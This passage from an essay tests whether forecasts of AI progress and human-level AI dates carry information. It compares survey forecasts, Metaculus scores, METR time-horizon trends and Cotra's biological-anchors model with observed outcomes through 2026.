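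## The case that AI dates carry information

A forecast can be checked against what happens, whereas no fact settles whether a juror awarded the right amount in punitive damages. If someone forecasts the score AI will reach on a test by December, we can compare that number with the actual score, and enough of these comparisons can show whether people's forecasts track the facts. Very few of the dates forecast for human-level AI have passed, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts of smaller steps.

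### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. Most of these people had found the survey through the AI Digest website's newsletter or social media posts. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were not typical.

| Question | Figure when people answered | Median forecast | Outcome |
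|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, expert level = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
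| Americans naming technology as the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath median was almost exactly right, though partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so combining the two groups gave a more accurate median than either. Still, the forecasts shifted in response to the new evidence, which removed most of the error.

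Some participants also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Those ranges contained the answer 76.5% of the time for FrontierMath, close to the intended 80%, but only 57.7% of the time for revenue.

Most of these questions are weak tests of Yudkowsky's idea. A percentage has fixed ends, and the survey told people the current score, so nobody had to invent a scale. Revenue is closer to a juror's problem because dollars have no upper limit, and actual revenue was almost double the forecast. But the survey supplied a reference figure for revenue too, although it was out of date. Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the growth rates many participants cited would have led to at most $19.2 billion. They seem to have underestimated how fast the companies would grow, which is a mistaken belief rather than an arbitrary choice of units.

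Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, provides a broader check. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) reports that Metaculus forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 0.88 points on 56 questions about AI, and by 1.25 points on all 1,373 questions. The AI forecasts were informative, though less impressive than the rest.

### Errors in the same direction

Later forecasts missed more consistently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off and AI experts were closer, but all three groups underestimated progress. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025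 and 94% by September 2026.

If people's numbers came only from arbitrary private multipliers, their errors should scatter in both directions, and expertise shouldn't help. Errors that fall mostly on one side need a shared cause. Todd gives one for his own forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. After he revised that belief, his forecasts improved. Forecasters can correct a shared bias in this way, but they can't correct a single answer for a multiplier they don't know.

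But the errors could have other shared causes. Zwislocki and Goodman's listeners settled on similar average numbers without a modulus, so a group of forecasters could settle on a number that merely sounds reasonable. A common feeling that people exaggerate AI would push everyone's forecasts down. And company leaders, who presumably like AI more than most people do, gave the most optimistic forecasts, as we would expect on Yudkowsky's account. The lopsided errors are therefore stronger evidence against arbitrary multipliers than against the idea that forecasts express attitudes.

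The misses are also less independent than they look. Faster-than-expected progress in AI would make forecasts of maths scores, coding scores and revenue all too low at once, so several misses in the same 18 months are little more evidence than one. Some forecasters overestimated progress instead. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, made numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

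### Do researchers rank technologies alike?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether he had questioned the same people about other futuristic technologies. In the jury studies, people agreed more when they ranked cases than when they set dollar awards. Similarly, people who give different dates for AI could still agree on where it ranks among other technologies.

The surveys of AI researchers only partly answer the question. They covered dozens of milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, but according to Grace and colleagues, each participant in 2023 gave dates for only four of the 39 tasks, so nobody ranked the whole list. Nobody seems to have published how much of the variance in individual researchers' rankings the tasks explain, which would be the equivalent of the jury studies' 51%.

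Alexander lists the median forecasts for 32 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the two orders have a rank correlation of about 0.62. Only about 6% of the 2022 participants had also answered in 2016, so two largely different groups put the tasks in a similar order. Both expected AI to master Angry Birds early and to prove publishable mathematical theorems last. The correlation compares group medians, though, so it doesn't show how well any two researchers would agree.

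Agreement doesn't make the order right, either. When Alexander checked the 2016 medians in 2023, six had been too early and six too late, as unbiased forecasts should be. The 2022 medians did much worse. AI had already reached nine of the milestones or reached them soon afterwards, all earlier than the researchers expected. For example, they predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that they had put four to ten years away.

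Alexander puts the correlation between the order the 2022 researchers expected and the actual order of events at only 0.1 to 0.2, far below their agreement with the earlier researchers. A shared feeling about which tasks are hard would produce the same pattern, which weakens the case that their dates reflect knowledge. The correlation with events rests on the few tasks that AI had completed by mid-2023, but later progress in mathematics has not helped the rankings. The researchers' median date for publishable theorems was 2066 in the first survey and 2037 in the second. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

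Alexander suggests that "six years" may be a signal for "hard, but not impossible" whenever someone says it, so the predicted date keeps sliding forward. He compares this with Platt's law, the observation that forecasts always put powerful AI about thirty years away. The median slide between the surveys was three years. It would have been six if the researchers had kept giving the same number of years, and zero if they had held fixed beliefs and learned nothing new.

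### From 2060 to 2047

The date for machines doing every task moved from 2061 to 2060 between the first two surveys, then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, about fifteen months later. ChatGPT came out in between, so researchers may have been responding sensibly to evidence, or they may have had no stable opinion and been reacting to the excitement.

The question's wording did not cause the change, because it was the same in both years. The 2023 survey recruited from more venues, but researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the others. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the change was statistically significant among people who answered in years (p = .0001).

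The date for machines to do every task moved thirteen years earlier, and the dates for individual tasks moved an average of only one year earlier. In proportion to the waits, these changes are not very different, because the individual tasks were much closer to begin with. The wait for machines to do every task fell from 37 years to 24, a cut of about a third. A task ten years away in mid-2022 whose date moved up by one year would have been under eight years away by October 2023, a cut of about a quarter.

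The dates for automating every occupation are harder to defend. They went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then back to 2116 in 2023. It's hard to think of anything that happened in AI between 2016 and 2022 that should have added 28 years. I read the 2023 shift as people whose opinions were not very firm responding to real evidence, so I trust its direction more than its size.

### A yardstick for AI

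METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has produced something like a modulus for AI. It rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told its panel that the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours and asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. We would expect such close medians if a reference item removes the need for people to choose their own multipliers. But the 1.5-hour figure may also have anchored their answers, and medians don't show how far individuals disagreed.

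The numbers were probably also too low. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Although the groups were forecasting the same measure, they disagreed about when AI would reach eight-hour tasks. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Its greater benefit may come from the arithmetic. If the time horizon doubles every d months and is now H₀, the wait until it reaches H is:

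months = d × log₂(H / H₀)

Suppose two people agree that AI's time horizon doubles every four months, but one thinks human-level AI needs a horizon ten times longer than the other does. Their dates will differ by 4 × log₂(10), or about 13 months. When people simply name a number of years, a tenfold difference can mean 50 years versus 500.

For example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will become so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. Kokotajlo had thought this would require a time horizon of three years, but he cut that to one year because he found Anthropic's Opus 4.6 so impressive. That reason is close to a feeling about AI, but because the forecast has the time horizon doubling every four months, the cut brings the date forward by only about six months, and anyone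 who disagrees with it can restore the three-year requirement.

The weak point is the link between time horizon and the event being forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that it's unclear what time horizon their programming milestone requires, or whether any finite one would be enough. They also note that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will speed up.

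The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had no such yardstick. The question defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

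Those 26 years between the quartiles describe a typical expert's uncertainty, so they don't show that the experts disagree with one another. The contrast with the time horizon forecasts arises partly because one set of forecasts reached eight months ahead and the other reached decades ahead. Feelings could also have influenced the dates. 70% of superforecasters, 58% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years to be positive, and the more positive a group was, the earlier its date for eight-hour tasks. But there are only three groups, and they also differ in how much they know about AI.

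### Dates that come from a calculation

Yudkowsky's post dismissed dates based on Moore's Law as a "standard bogus method". The best-known later attempt to calculate a date is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, using several biological comparisons, or "anchors". One was the computing power of a human brain and another was all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. She then estimated how quickly the available computation would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation. At its simplest, the wait is:

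years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth factor)

The result was a 50% chance by 2052. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's summary of the report, also gives its estimates of 10% by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), in which he argues with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988, Moravec projected human-level AI for about 2010. He expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second by then, and they did so in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on computing power, on how fast knowledge of AI advances, and on how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph computing power, but they can't get a date from it without knowing the other two. Yudkowsky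 adds that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount a brain uses is no better a guide to what AI needs than the brain's 20 watts of power.

This objection differs from the one in 2007. It treats the calculation as a real attempt to estimate a date that fails because some of the inputs are unknown. Yudkowsky returns to the older argument only when he notes that Cotra's date was about thirty years away, as Platt's law predicts. He suggests that adjustable inputs let the model arrive at a date that already felt reasonable, so feeling can determine the answer even when there is a calculation.

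We can now check some of the inputs. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would become cheaper. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was actually about 200%. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, adjusted its estimate downwards, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Overall, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the assumed 3.6-fold. By the formula above, a trillionfold gap would take about 22 years to close at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

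When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, he got a date of 2030. Many current forecasts agree with that date, but their agreement doesn't show that it is right. The revision still answers part of Yudkowsky's charge. Cotra's date depended on assumptions about the world, so people could find the faulty one and replace it, which they couldn't do with "five hundred years".

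Yudkowsky's own forecasting record is mixed. He said that Cotra's dates were too late, which now looks right. The input that failed in her forecast was a measure of advancing knowledge, the part he had said was hard to graph. But he also wrongly suspected that making GPT-style models larger would stop helping not far beyond the level of GPT-3. Calling the dates too late assumes that an AI date can be more or less accurate, which is hard to say of a pure expression of feeling.

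### From next year's scores to human-level AI

Someone can be good at predicting next year's AI benchmark scores and still have no idea when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of results could not show whose date was better. People who agree about benchmarks can still differ by decades on when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores mean for real work.

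The same uncertainty applies to AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds.

A better test is a long-range forecast that we can already check. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would not solve an unsolved maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward, until about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. The researchers expected this to take about thirty years, the same distance as in Platt's law, but it apparently took less than two.

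This forecast supports Yudkowsky's argument more than any of the others. It suggests that when researchers have no trend to extend and the task feels extremely hard, their estimates in years may contain very little information about time. Forecasters succeeded mostly on questions where they had a recent score to start from and had to look only a year ahead. Forecasting human-level AI used to be much more like forecasting the maths problem, but trends in time horizons and computation have since made it a little more like forecasting the benchmarks, at least for people who use those trends.

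### What became of "five hundred years"

The researcher who said "Five hundred years" made his forecast by 2007, which puts human-level AI in about 2500. AI still can't do everything people can, so his forecast hasn't strictly been proven wrong. But if AI reaches human level by 2100, as most experts on the 2026 panel expect for non-physical work, his figure will have been more than five times the actual wait.

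Some forecasters expect "five hundred years" to be wrong by much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote in November that AI able to replace all of a leading company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Several of these forecasters helped write the scenario that predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than doing every job. But even if they are wrong by several decades, "five hundred years" would still be far too long. An error that large wouldn't tell us whether the researcher was expressing a feeling, because an honest estimate could have been just as wrong.
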